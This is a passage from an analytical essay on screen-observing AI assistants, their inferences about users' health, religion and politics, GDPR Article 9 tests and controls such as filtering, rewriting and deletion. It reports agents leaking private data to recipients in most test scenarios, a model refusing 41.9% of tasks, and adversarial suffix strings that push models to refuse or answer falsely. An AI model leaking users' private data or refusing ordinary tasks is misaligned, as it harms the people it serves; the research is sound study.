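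A second team, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), tested the same system in *Behavior Latticing*. They recorded nine people's screens for at least four days and asked them to rate the accuracy of statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The general user model's statements averaged 1.72. The team's own system, which infers the motives behind behaviour, averaged 1.30, a difference that could be due to chance. It inferred, for example, that one participant avoided decisions about her own career. One person who tried it said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. Such statements come close to describing mental health without naming a condition. But the software discarded screenshots that showed sensitive web addresses, so these ratings also leave out much of what Ruth would worry about.

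### Suicidal thoughts and phone screens

One study, *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues, 2026), directly tested health inference from screen recordings. The researchers recruited 79 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. With the participants' consent, an app captured their phone screens every five seconds of use for 28 days. Six times a day, a short survey asked whether they were having suicidal thoughts at that moment. The researchers had usable data from 70 people and trained vision-language models on the screenshots from the two hours before each completed survey.

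The researchers reported the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen moment with suicidal thoughts than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. A model trained on the first 70% of each person's surveys and tested on the rest scored 0.83. When tested on people it hadn't trained on, the model scored about 0.50.

So almost nothing the model learned about these participants carried over to other people. Part of the 0.83 score came from recognising which participants often had such thoughts. Within each participant's surveys, the median score was 0.70.

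An assistant on a new user's laptop has no surveys to learn from. Jacobucci and colleagues also tested a closer match to that situation, using general-purpose models with no training on the participants. These scored between 0.55 and 0.58, only slightly better than chance. But the test was hard, because the models were small by current standards, everyone in the study was already at risk, and the task was to infer how a person felt at one moment. It is surely easier to tell whether somebody is in treatment at all.

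One of the trained models was small enough to run on a phone and still scored 0.81, so such inferences don't require a company's servers.

On-screen content seems to matter more than screen time. In *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing*, Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues (2025) apparently studied the same 79 people and found that words from a list developed for a crisis line appeared more often on screen when participants reported suicidal thoughts. Some studies covered by the review *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* linked longer screen time to depression, while others found no connection.

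### Why continuous observation is different

A Reddit comment shows its author in one setting, while Ruth's assistant can compare the pharmacy's page, her calendar and Daniel's messages. The Indian results suggest that this wider access matters because the best source depends on the attribute. YouTube searches gave the best guesses about religion and ChatGPT histories the best guesses about votes, and an assistant that reads the screen has access to both. Zaman and Garimella tested each source separately, so their figures don't show how much better a model would do with all four.

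Studies of images report similar findings. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) notes that combining signals from several pictures allows increasingly detailed profiles. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduces a set of thousands of labelled photos for testing this, and reports that models guess more accurately when they analyse the connections between a person's photos in addition to each photo individually. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) extends such tests to everyday videos, including those from smart glasses.

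Elsaghbini (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing*, found that even a short browsing session can often identify the person behind it. The finding concerns identity, not beliefs or health, but identifying people this way would let a data broker link scattered records about the same person. An assistant doesn't need the technique, because it runs on a known user's laptop.

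Zhao and colleagues' system detected that one participant checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in programming contests and his peers' salaries, and inferred that he judged himself by comparison with others. He knew about all three habits but hadn't connected them, and no single page on his screen would have supported the inference.

More data doesn't always help. As Llama 3.3 read more of each ChatGPT history, its accuracy in inferring the user's country rose from 59% after the first twentieth to 81% at the end. For Brazilian users, however, accuracy fell from 94% after a quarter of the history to 81%. In Wang and colleagues' invented conversations, length explained only about 4% of the variation in how many attributes GPT-5.4 tried to infer. One of Zhao and colleagues' participants was recorded during her spring break and found that several statements described her only as she was then.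 Several clues can also mislead for the same reason. If Ruth's brother is ill, the pharmacy page and a worried message to him both wrongly suggest that she has depression.

An assistant can also learn over time from its user's reactions. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop assistant called Coco, which uses the general user model to write propositions and can run on a single powerful computer at home. Coco judges whether help was welcome by whether the user accepts or dismisses its suggestions. Over a week with ten people, its average F1 score for deciding when to offer help rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Coco was learning when to interrupt, not what its users believed. But Jacobucci and colleagues' model succeeded only after it had learned from the same person, and Coco shows how an assistant could collect some of that feedback without surveys.

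### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how accurately an assistant can infer religion, politics or sexual orientation from screen recordings that people agreed to share. Even for health, the phone study covers only one state of mind in one high-risk group. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with files on a personal computer, includes profiling the owner, but its categories are preferences, habits, schedules, reflections and ways of working.

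Ethical concerns explain some of the gap in evidence about sensitive inferences. Zaman and Garimella asked their Indian volunteers about caste but did not have the model infer it, because they feared legitimising caste profiling. Zhao and colleagues discarded sensitive screens, and Shaikh and colleagues let people skip sensitive propositions. These decisions are easy to defend, but they mean that the figures quoted for these systems mostly cover the inferences users mind least.

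A study that filled the gap would need several hundred people, recruited from outside the researchers' circle. Before any recording, participants would answer questions about their health, religion, politics and sexuality, and the assistant would not see the answers. In a sample of 300, an attribute that 3% of people have would appear about nine times, so the researchers would have to recruit extra people with uncommon attributes and adjust the results to account for this.

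The assistant would then run for at least a month. The researchers would measure how many propositions about protected attributes it stores without being asked, how many of those are true, and how many of the people with an attribute it identifies. They would also measure what a model could infer from the same recordings if somebody, such as an employer or an advertiser, asked it directly. They would compare both sets of results with guesses based only on age, sex and region, and check the confidence scores separately for sensitive propositions.

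They would also repeat the test without the screens where people state the attribute outright, to separate inference from disclosure. To show how much continuous observation adds, they would compare results after one day, one week and one month, and compare results from single apps with results from the whole screen.

Ruth could consent to all of this, but Daniel's messages would be in the recordings too. The researchers could ask for his consent too, or have software on her laptop remove other people's messages before anyone saw them. The second option is simpler, but it would remove some of the best evidence about Ruth, so the study would underestimate what an ordinary assistant could infer.

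## When a guess becomes sensitive data

Suppose Ruth's assistant reads the pharmacy page and writes "Ruth has depression" with a confidence of 0.3. By the assistant's own estimate the sentence is probably false, and its maker may never have wanted to know. Lawyers have used four tests to decide whether Article 9 applies to a guess like this:

- Capability: the data could reveal the attribute, whether or not anyone has tried to work it out.
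- Intent: the controller means to infer the attribute.
- Certainty: the inference is reasonably reliable.
- Treatment: the controller treats the person as having the attribute.

The choice has mattered more since 5 February 2026, when the UK narrowed its general ban on significant decisions made solely by automated means to those based at least partly on special category data (Bevan Brittan, 2026). If an employer's software turned Ruth down for a promotion because of that 0.3, with no human involved, the ban would help her only if the sentence counted as health data.

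### What the Court of Justice requires

The CJEU uses the capability test, and under *Meta Platforms* neither the controller's intention nor the accuracy of the information matters. In the later *Lindenapotheke* case, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), it does not matter that the medicines are intended for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability". The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran also reads the judgment as not requiring absolute certainty.

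The judges gave no figure, so nobody knows how probable a guess must be to count as sensitive data. Their later ruling on doping bans shows that some evidence is too weak, but it doesn't settle whether a probability of 0.3 would be too low.

Advocate General Szpunar had suggested a stricter test. According to Fratini (2024), he proposed that the orders were not health data if they supported only "hypothetical or imprecise conclusions" about the customer's health, and the German court would have had to check whether that was the case. The judges didn't follow him, and Härting, a German law firm, describes the resulting line of cases as an extremely broad interpretation of Article 9.

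For health, a low score shouldn't matter for another reason. Recital 35 of the GDPR, quoted in full in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 25 April 2024* (Szpunar, 2024), lists "disease risk" as health data, and a risk is a probability. A company might reply that disease risk means the chance of falling ill later, whereas the 0.3 expresses doubt about whether Ruth is ill now. That distinction seems weak, since the recital covers both current and future health. But Recital 35 has no equivalent for religion or politics, so the argument works for only some of the protected attributes.

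### The ICO's two questions

The ICO used to consider how certain an inference was. Under its earlier guidance, as Inside Privacy described it, an inference drawn with "a reasonable degree of certainty" was special category data, but an "educated guess" was not. Inside Privacy predicted that this distinction would cause problems because the line between the two was unclear.

The ICO dropped that line in April 2024. Under its *What is special category data?*, an inference falls within Article 9 if an organisation processes data intending to make that inference or to treat someone differently because of it. This applies "regardless of how confident you are that the inference is correct". The ICO says its underlying policy hasn't changed, only its explanation. It still takes this position on its *Special category data* page now that the UK's 2025 data-protection reforms are in force.

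In one ICO example similar to Ruth's donation, a social media user posts that they are at a place of worship. The post alone is unlikely to be special category data, because people visit such places for many reasons. If the platform infers the user's religion from it, or targets advertising on that basis, Article 9 applies. By the same reasoning, a log entry recording £20 to the church's appeal would be ordinary personal data, but an entry saying "Ruth is a practising Christian" would be special category data.

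The ICO is more lenient than the CJEU about data from which sensitive facts could be inferred. It says a company needs no Article 9 condition just to hold customers' surnames, although many surnames suggest an ethnicity. It also says that a single GP or hospital appointment reveals nothing about health, since it may be a check-up, but that a list of appointments at an osteopath's clinic may reveal something. Ruth's first entry for Dr Okafor might therefore be ordinary data in Britain, while a series of Thursday evening entries might not be. A company that follows this guidance for its British users could still breach EU law if it treats users in Ireland the same way.

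The ICO returned to inferences in *AdTech 3.0*, a report published on 13 November 2026 about advertising that uses language models and agents. Section 4.3 covers profiling, inferences and special category data. The report applies existing law and ICO positions. Its central finding is that the technology creates no new set of data-protection requirements, so the two questions from 2024 still apply. But the ICO warns that systems may combine conversations, behaviour and other signals to infer things a person "wouldn't reasonably expect". It expects organisations to understand which inferences influence the choice of advertisements, and whether special category data are involved.

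That expectation makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance, which is the weak point of any test based on intent. The maker of an open-ended assistant can truthfully say that nobody asked it to infer depression, but the maker did tell it to write down whatever it could conclude about the user, knowing that users have illnesses. A regulator should probably treat that as intent. The ICO's January report on agents, which also covers unplanned sensitive inferences, comes close to that position.

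### Sensitive data collected by accident

Intent matters less in EU law, where it may affect what a controller has to do about sensitive data but not whether the data are sensitive. In 2019 the CJEU held in *GC and Others* that Article 9 applies to search engines, though only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator can't check the whole web in advance, so its duties begin when somebody asks it to remove a result.

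Draft guidelines from the EDPB (2026), the board through which Europe's data-protection authorities now give joint advice, would extend this reasoning to some web scraping for AI training. The sensitive data must be incidental and residual, meaning that the controller didn't want them but collected some despite measures to prevent it. The activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways, and the controller must find it difficult or impossible to tell which data are sensitive. The controller must also filter out sensitive data before collection, delete any it later identifies, and keep such data out of the system's output. The EDPB warns that this is not a general exemption.

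An assistant's maker might try the same argument for a pharmacy page caught in a screenshot. It would struggle to meet the condition about difficulty, because its model reads the screen closely enough to describe what the user is doing and can presumably recognise a page about antidepressants. The argument fails altogether for the proposition, because the assistant wrote that sentence itself. The maker can't say that it arrived with other data despite efforts to keep it out.

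### Scholars on the tests

Wachter's 2019 account of the case law, now superseded, combined intent with reliability. Solove thinks the capability test covers almost everything and would regulate harm and risk instead. Hashish (2025), in *Smart Inference-Driven Risks*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same cases and wants lawmakers elsewhere, especially in Egypt, to recognise inferences as sensitive data, with risk to the person as the criterion. Under this proposal, information outside the usual list of sensitive data would also qualify if revealing it could cause serious harm.

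Risk is a good reason to protect low-confidence guesses, since an employer can act on a guess with a confidence score of 0.3. But risk is less useful as a test of what counts as sensitive, because the assistant's maker would have to estimate the danger of each sentence before knowing which rules applied. Colorado's rules, as Hashish describes them, are easier to apply. They cover inferences that a controller draws from personal data and uses "to indicate" sensitive data about someone. That excludes an unread screenshot but includes a sentence saying that Ruth has depression, whatever its confidence score.

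### Whether a false guess is protected

The CJEU and the ICO agree that information about a person can be sensitive data even if it is false. The Grand Chamber of the CJEU confirmed this in December 2025 in *Russmedia*, a case about an anonymous online advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that the claims about her sex life were sensitive data whether or not they were true.

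Although the marketplace hadn't written the advertisement and didn't know it was false, the court required such sites to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. Under the ruling, reproduced in *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025) by the EU's fundamental-rights agency (FRA), a site must refuse such an advertisement about somebody else unless the advertiser shows that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. Those duties concern publication, so they don't cover an assistant that shows its conclusions only to Ruth, but the court's ruling on false data isn't limited to publication.

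Article 9 should cover false guesses as well as true ones, even though "reveal" normally implies that what is revealed is true. Otherwise, a company would have to find out whether Ruth was depressed before it knew whether it had been allowed to guess, and Ruth would have to disclose her medical history in order to complain. The GDPR's accuracy principle applies in addition to Article 9. The ICO reminds organisations that if they use inferred data to influence how they deal with people, the data must not be inaccurate, inadequate or irrelevant for the purpose.

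If the company corrected a false guess about Ruth to "Ruth does not have depression", it would still hold data about her health. Deleting the guess would avoid this. When the general user model reduces a proposition's confidence to zero, it neither corrects nor deletes the proposition, because it keeps the sentence on file.

### How fast a guess improves

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of people have some attribute. A signal, such as visiting a certain kind of web page, appears in 90% of those who have it and in 5% of those who don't. Only about 27% of people who show the signal have the attribute, because the base rate is so low.

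Among a million users, 20,000 have the attribute and 980,000 do not. The signal marks 18,000 of the first group correctly and 49,000 of the second group wrongly. The probability that a marked person has the attribute is therefore

$$\frac{18{,}000}{18{,}000 + 49{,}000} \approx 0.27$$

With $n$ independent signals, all present, the probability becomes

$$P_n = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9^n}{0.02 \times 0.9^n + 0.98 \times 0.05^n}$$

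"Independent" here means that showing one signal makes another no more likely, both among people who have the attribute and among people who don't.

| Signals present | Marked correctly | Marked wrongly | Probability of the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| Two | 16,200 | 2,450 | 87% |
| Three | 14,580 | about 120 | 99% |

Real signals are rarely independent, because one cause often produces several. If Ruth's brother is ill, she may read about his medicine, message him about side effects and search for clinics near his home. Suppose 40% of the people wrongly marked by the first signal also show the second, instead of 5%, while the share among people with the attribute stays at 90%. Then 16,200 people with the attribute and 19,600 without it show both signals, and the probability is about 45%, instead of the 87% for independent signals. If the second signal is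 a copy of the first, such as an order confirmation after an order, the probability stays at 27%.

The example suggests that the certainty test has a worse problem than vagueness. With a threshold of 50%, Article 9 would cover none of the 67,000 people marked by one signal. Yet each of them is about 13 times as likely to have the attribute as an average user, which is enough for an advertiser or insurer to act on, and 49,000 of them would be treated as having an attribute they don't have.

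The capability test also needs some lower limit, because without one it would cover even the absence of a page visit. A user who doesn't show the signal has about a 0.2% probability of having the condition, down from 2%, so the absence statistically reveals something about health. A court can't have meant to protect that.

### A screenshot, a low score and a neutral sentence

The tests differ most clearly when applied to three things an assistant might keep. The last is the kind of neutral statement a scheduling assistant could store to avoid recording Ruth's therapy.

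| Test | Screenshot of the sertraline page | "Ruth has depression" (0.3) | "Ruth is busy every Thursday from 6 to 6.50 pm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Probably sensitive, especially alongside her calendar and messages | Sensitive | Not by itself, but sensitive if other stored data allow the deduction |
| Intent | Not sensitive if the software only stores it for searching | Sensitive, if a general instruction to draw conclusions counts as intent | Not sensitive until someone asks what the appointment is for |
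| Certainty | Not sensitive | Not sensitive | Not sensitive |
| Treatment | Not sensitive | Sensitive once the assistant acts on it, for example by holding back notifications | Not sensitive until an answer derived from it changes how someone treats her |

The neutral sentence is the hardest case. If someone later asks the assistant whether Ruth is in therapy, its model could combine the Thursday slot and the pharmacy page with background information about how long therapy sessions usually last, and answer yes without the assistant ever storing that answer.

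Under the capability test, whether the Thursday sentence is sensitive depends on what else the company holds and how good its model is. The same sentence could become sensitive when the company installs a better model. Under the intent test, Article 9 applies when someone asks the question, so the maker has a definite point at which to check. Until then the sentence has only ordinary protection, and a thief who copies the user model can ask the same question elsewhere.

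### What each test would make a designer do

A designer who expects the certainty test can easily avoid it by keeping the scores low. In the general user model, a language model chooses the score, so a one-line instruction to be cautious could keep every health proposition below the threshold. The assistant would work much as before, because it can act on propositions scored at 0.5 or less. A designer could also store three separate clues, each worth 27%, and never record the conclusion that they might make nearly certain together.

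The intent test gives a company a reason not to measure how often its assistant infers illnesses, because it can then say it didn't mean to infer them. Like California's rule on the purpose of inferring characteristics, the test also gives the company a reason to keep raw captures and make the inferences later. Asking what a reasonable maker would have foreseen, instead of what the company intended, would remove most of that advantage.

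If only the assistant's treatment of a person mattered, a designer could store any conclusion about them as long as it was used carefully. Ruth would have to show that the assistant had acted on the sentence about depression, which is difficult when the effect is a notification that arrived an hour late.

The capability test gives designers a reason to filter what they capture and to prevent sensitive inferences. Lewis Silkin (2026) already advises organisations to adopt technical measures that stop agents from accidentally using or inferring special category data. But if almost everything on a screen might be sensitive, it is easier to ask for one sweeping consent at installation, without separating sensitive data from the rest. Such broad consent may well be invalid, though the maker might not find out for years.

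Under any of the tests except capability, a designer might also try vague labels. "Ruth has depression" could become "Ruth prefers a gentler pace in the evenings" or "interested in wellbeing". Sometimes this is an improvement, because the new label is less specific and would mislead fewer people. But if the assistant gives the label only to people it takes to be depressed and treats them accordingly, the label just hides the inference. Rantos, quoted by JD Supra, doubted whether an interest in a subject can be separated from membership of a category, and that doubt applies here. The ICO also counts "inferred political interests" as special category data when a platform derives them from its guesses about users' beliefs and uses them to target content. A regulator would therefore need to see which users receive the label and what the assistant does differently for them.

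## Whether inference and retention can be limited in practice

If a regulator told the maker of Ruth's assistant to stop storing conclusions about her health, the maker could exclude certain apps and websites from the captures, filter the captures, restrict what the software may write, restrict who can search the results, or delete the results after a time. Researchers and journalists have tested versions of most of these controls. All of them have gaps, and some of the more thorough ones also remove things the user wants to keep.

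### Excluding apps and websites

Exclusion is the simplest control because the software doesn't have to understand what is on the screen. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, a user can enter a website's address to keep that site out of Recall's snapshots while it is open in the current tab. This works in Edge, Chrome, Firefox and Opera. In other browsers built on the same code as Chrome, Recall can skip private windows but not specific sites.

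Microsoft admits that an excluded site's name can still appear in open tabs or the browser's history, and that its content can appear when another site embeds it. This hardly matters for an online pharmacy, but the name of an HIV clinic or a divorce lawyer in a background tab may be enough to support a sensitive inference.

The bigger difficulty is that Ruth has to know in advance what to exclude. She probably wouldn't have listed the website of a pharmacy she had never visited. If she notices afterwards, she can have Recall delete every snapshot that shows the site, which works fairly well in a product that stores only snapshots. But she can't sensibly exclude her calendar or messages, because an assistant would be little use to her without them.

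A product can also save only what the user selects, as Huculak reports of Microsoft's Project Pantheon. This protects Ruth if she forgets to stop something from being saved. But it also rules out most unprompted help, such as pointing out that a user invited to a wedding owns no suit, because users are unlikely to save the invitation for that purpose.

### Filtering what the software has captured

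Recall also checks the content of its snapshots with a filter that runs on the PC. The filter uses the same classification engine as Purview, a Microsoft product that detects and labels sensitive information. If the filter detects something sensitive, Recall shouldn't save the snapshot.

In December 2024 the journalist Avram Piltch tested Recall's sensitive-information filter for the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. Recall captured a card number he typed into Notepad next to the words "Capital One Visa", a PDF loan application with a social security number, and a web page he had built with an explicit prompt for a credit card number. The filter worked on the payment pages of two real online shops. Microsoft replied that it would continue to improve the filter and asked people to report what it missed. Piltch later repeated the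 test for The Register. According to TechRadar's *Don't trust Windows 11's Recall feature?*, the filter then kept card numbers and similar details out of many screenshots, but not all.

One person ran both tests and was looking for failures, so the tests don't give an error rate. The results are still discouraging, because a card number, with its standard length and check digit, is about the easiest sensitive item to recognise. A page about sertraline has no such format, and Daniel's message that he will stay at his sister's another week contains no sensitive word.

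The general user model's audit step relies on a language model, which can interpret a message like Daniel's. Shaikh and colleagues tested that step on the same 18 inboxes they used to measure accuracy. Participants flagged seven of the 180 propositions (3.9%) as privacy violations. The researchers also confirmed that no proposition repeated a card number, phone number or address word for word. Participants rated the accuracy of the system's account of what they share and with whom at 6.06 out of 7 on average.

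Two people accounted for five of the seven flags, and at least 14 of the 18 participants flagged nothing. One of the two was surprised that the system had named friends from messages. The other complained about a proposition drawn from a phishing email. The system had taken the email as evidence of the participant's interests and given the proposition a fairly high score. So the audit step had let through information about other people and a scammer's text.

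These results provide little evidence of how well the step works, because Shaikh and colleagues don't report how many observations it blocked and didn't run the system without it for comparison. The step may have removed a great deal, or a typical inbox may contain few things that people mind a computer knowing.

If the 3.9% rate held for an assistant that wrote 200 propositions a day, it would store about eight unwanted ones daily, or more than 230 a month. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because seven flags are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if every judgment were independent, the rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 8%. A screen also shows much that never reaches an inbox, so the rate for a screen-observing assistant may be different.

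In the screen study, the participant who objected to saved inferences on sensitive topics wanted the system to apply a stricter standard than their own behaviour implied. They also said the audit step should be open to audit.

A filter must read sensitive content in order to block it, and better models won't remove this problem. If the filter runs on a company's servers, the company has already processed the data it meant to avoid. Running the filter on the user's device would help, and *GRASP* (2026) describes a small language model intended for local use. The model rewrites text to hide personal attributes, tries to infer them from the result as an attacker would, and judges how much meaning was lost.

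The other problem is that the step infers permission from the user's past behavior. If Ruth has told her sister about her therapy in a message, the module may conclude that she is happy to share the subject. Under contextual integrity, a sister and an assistant are different recipients, and a norm about one is no evidence of a norm about the other. The module therefore applies the theory using evidence about the wrong recipient. It also has the least evidence in a new user's first days. Shaikh and colleagues mention that users could in principle state their own norms. An instruction such as "Nothing about my health" would be a much better basis than any amount of observation.

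### Rewriting the evidence

Software could also keep an observation but remove the clues to a sensitive attribute. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* tests this on online comments. One model guesses an attribute and writes out its reasoning step by step, and another identifies the words that most influenced the guess. A third model rewrites those parts of the text, and the process repeats.

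On one set of invented comments, this cut the share of attributes that GPT-4o guessed correctly from 71% to 27–28%. On a second set, the share fell from 71% to 34–41%. A language model scored the new text between 81% and 87% for being readable and keeping its meaning.

The protection varied widely by attribute. With a smaller model as the attacker, correct guesses fell from 74% to 7% for location and from 57% to 29% for relationship status, but only from 51% to 41% for income. None of these attributes is special category data, and the study used text, not screens.

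Those scores also understate how much less useful an assistant would become, because they measure whether a comment still reads well. Gumbo could suggest suit rentals in Chicago only because it had the user's location. Rewriting the observation to hide that location would have kept it readable but made the suggestion useless.

The same researchers got much closer to zero by adding a short string of words to the end of a text, designed to make a model refuse to answer questions about the writer. With the string alone, correct guesses fell below 7% on the open models they tried, though an attacker who guessed at random after every refusal would still be right between 13% and 18% of the time. Designing such a string requires access to the probabilities inside the model. For one model that tended to answer anyway, they designed strings that pushed it towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for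 a woman. An assistant's maker should not copy that, because a false statement about Ruth's health is both health data and inaccurate.

The strings make more sense for someone who doesn't control the software, such as Daniel, who could in theory attach one to his messages. But he would have to guess which model Ruth's assistant uses and explain the nonsensical text to her.

### Restricting what the assistant may write

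Checking finished propositions ought to be easier than checking screenshots, because a proposition is one plain sentence, such as "Ruth has depression," that needs no interpretation. The general user model has no such check, though its prompts already include instructions to keep scores conservative and not to assume that people engaged with an app just because it appeared on the screen. A maker could add an instruction to write nothing about health, and have a second model reject any sentence that broke it. That check would have to run again after revision, because revising propositions that don't mention health can produce one that does.

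Nobody appears to have published a test of such a rule on a screen-observing assistant. The nearest evidence comes from ChatGPT, which stored some special category data despite OpenAI's policy of not doing so unless the user asks. A dedicated check would probably do better, but if it caught 90% of the eight unwanted propositions a day in the illustration above, about 24 a month would still get through.

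A list of permitted subjects would fail more safely than a list of banned ones, because anything the check didn't recognise would be excluded. Sometimes the assistant would be only slightly less useful as a result. Without financial inferences, Gumbo could still have found the suit rentals, losing only the word "cheap".

### Restricting queries and disclosure

In the general user model, applications need the user's permission to change propositions directly, but they can search the propositions and the underlying observations in ordinary language. The search options include the time range and the variety of results. Shaikh and colleagues describe no option that would let Ruth give an application access to information about her calendar but not about her health.

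A restriction by subject would also have to cover conclusions that the software draws only when somebody searches. Recall writes no propositions about its user, but Microsoft says its search can return results about the emotions that people in images appear to show. (Microsoft adds that these results don't rely on facial recognition and may not match how the people actually feel.)

The best evidence on whether assistants share information only where appropriate comes from *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), which tested 15 AI agents that work across a person's apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each of the 117 scenarios set an everyday task and a recipient, and specified which items the output had to include and which it had to leave out. An agent leaked if any forbidden item appeared in what it wrote. Ruth's email to her manager about "a change at home"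 would count as a leak.

Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Agents that completed the tasks better did not necessarily leak less. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks. It leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted.

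Goel and Gurevych used a search procedure that favoured scenarios in which other agents had leaked, so the figures are useful for comparing agents, but not for estimating what happens in ordinary use. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague, Nora, the remaining items on a to-do list. It sent all 12, and the scoring model flagged four, including items about a plumber and a vet, though some users would say Claude had done what it was asked. In a clearer case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three people into a status update for a peer.

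Agents that received only a text description of the interface leaked about as often as those that also saw screenshots, although the samples were small. The researchers blame the volume of material from different apps that an agent has to sort through, and a user model would add to it.

On three of the models, a restrictive prompt that told the agent to read only the fields the task required and to leave out neighbouring content cut leakage on attempted tasks from 51.7% to 19.0%. Two other prompts did slightly better, at about 16%. One gave the agent a short set of privacy criteria, and the other made it name the recipient and the norms that applied to that person before writing. All three prompts also raised the share of outputs that included everything required, though the restrictive one made the outputs somewhat less rich.

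The researchers also tried a separate model that redacted each draft before the agent sent it. Leakage across all tasks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of outputs containing everything required also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it deleted required items along with forbidden ones. This is a problem for independent checks on an assistant, because a filter needs a lot of information about the user's business to remove the right things.

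A fall to 16% or 19% is a large improvement, but a company still could not describe it to a regulator as compliance. The experiment left out long-term memory, and it tested whether agents pass on what they can see, not whether they can be stopped from drawing inferences from it or storing it.

### Decay without deletion

Most propositions matter for a few days, so expiry could limit the damage from whatever the earlier controls miss. The general user model's decay score looks like an expiry mechanism, but it only moves a proposition down the search results. Under the published formula, relevance halves every

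$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{2\alpha} \text{ days}$$

where $\alpha$ is the decay score. With the lowest score, 0.1, relevance halves every three and a half days, and a month-old proposition keeps about 0.25% of what it had.

Declining relevance does not amount to forgetting, because search ranks propositions against each other. If only one proposition in Ruth's user model contains the word "therapist", a search for that word will put it first even after a year, however low its relevance has fallen, because nothing else matches.

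According to the paper's text, a sensitive proposition with a high score should fade slowly, but under its formula it would fade quickly. A model that follows the text would probably give Ruth's depression a high score because it is a lasting condition. The formula would then push it down the results within days, while software built to match the text would keep it near the top for much longer. Either way, the proposition would stay on the disk. Anyone checking a real product would have to read the code to see which rule it uses.

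Disagreeing with the assistant doesn't remove the sentence either, because a proposition stays on file even if its confidence falls to zero. If Gumbo had suggested a support group and Ruth had clicked "thumbs down", Gumbo would have recorded her click as a new observation, that the user disliked the suggestion of a support group, and fed it back into the model.

For an expiry date to be effective, the system would have to delete the proposition, its reasoning and the observations behind it, as the duty to limit storage requires once nobody needs them. The maker could set different periods for different inferences, perhaps two days for a mood and a year for a preferred file format. Each period would have to run from the date of the evidence rather than the latest rewording. Otherwise each revision could restart the period, and the system could still hold a guess about a bad week in March at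 Christmas.

### What survives when the screenshot is gone

Suppose Ruth finds the screenshot of the sertraline page and deletes it instead of waiting for an expiry date. In a system built like the general user model, the following would remain.

| What remains | What it contains | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The text description of the screen | The drug's name, and that Ruth read the side effects | Deleting the observation as well as the image |
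| "Ruth is taking or considering an antidepressant" (0.5) | The conclusion | Following the link from the observation to the proposition |
| The reasoning stored with it | The evidence again, in words | Deleting it with the proposition |
| "Ruth is depressed after the breakdown of her relationship" (0.7) | A conclusion from several sources | Deleting it, or rewriting it from the evidence that is left |
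| Drafts, prompts and exports that used any of these | Whatever the assistant passed on | Asking each recipient |

Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that saved memories typically sit in storage that a company can search, much like a customer database, whereas what a model learned in training is spread through its parameters. A company therefore can't excuse a failure to delete saved memories by saying that AI is unable to forget.

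To delete derived records too, the software must track which records came from which. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that deletion is faithful only if it also removes whatever the system derived from the deleted content, and proposes tracking where each message came from, as programmers' tools already do for files. The general user model links each proposition to the observations behind it so that users can see why it exists, but Shaikh and colleagues describe no procedure for following those links when someone deletes something.

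Existing assistants have similar trouble with deletion. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) notes that some memory systems store the same information as raw conversation, extracted facts and condensed notes, so deleting one copy leaves the others. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT handles deletion separately for memories, chat history, files and connected apps. The survey also finds that research on forgetting has dealt almost entirely with trained models, and hardly at all with deletion that spreads through an agent's memory.

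Without links, the software has to search for everything related to a request. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 secrets written by people, across five memory designs and four language models. One bottleneck was that the deletion methods couldn't remove records their search had missed. If Ruth asked her assistant to forget her therapy, a search for related wording would probably miss the record "Ruth is busy every Thursday from 6 to 6.50 pm".

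Deleting data can itself reveal information, according to the survey. If Ruth removed every Thursday evening from an otherwise complete record, anyone who saw the gaps could ask what happened on Thursdays.

### The price of complete deletion

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) measured how much ordinary deletion leaves behind and how much complete deletion destroys. The researchers planted 35 secrets in conversations and had a small language model write memories from them. In 14 cases, the model copied the exact secret into a memory. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and current encryption keys could recover all 35 secrets. Schemes that gave each record or each period its own key still left 22 recoverable.

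Their own method left none. It encrypts each memory with a key computed from the keys of its source memories. When a user deletes a source, the system destroys that source's key, which makes everything derived from it unreadable, including summaries of summaries. The system doesn't have to check whether a derived memory still contains the secret.

It therefore destroys harmless memories too. If a memory draws on $f$ pieces of source material and the user deletes a random share $p$ of all the material, the chance that the memory survives is about

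$$(1-p)^f$$

If 1% of observations are deleted, a proposition that rests on three of them survives 97% of the time, and one that rests on a hundred survives 37% of the time. The memories in the experiment typically drew on more than a hundred turns of conversation, and deleting 1% of the turns erased 74.8% of the memories.

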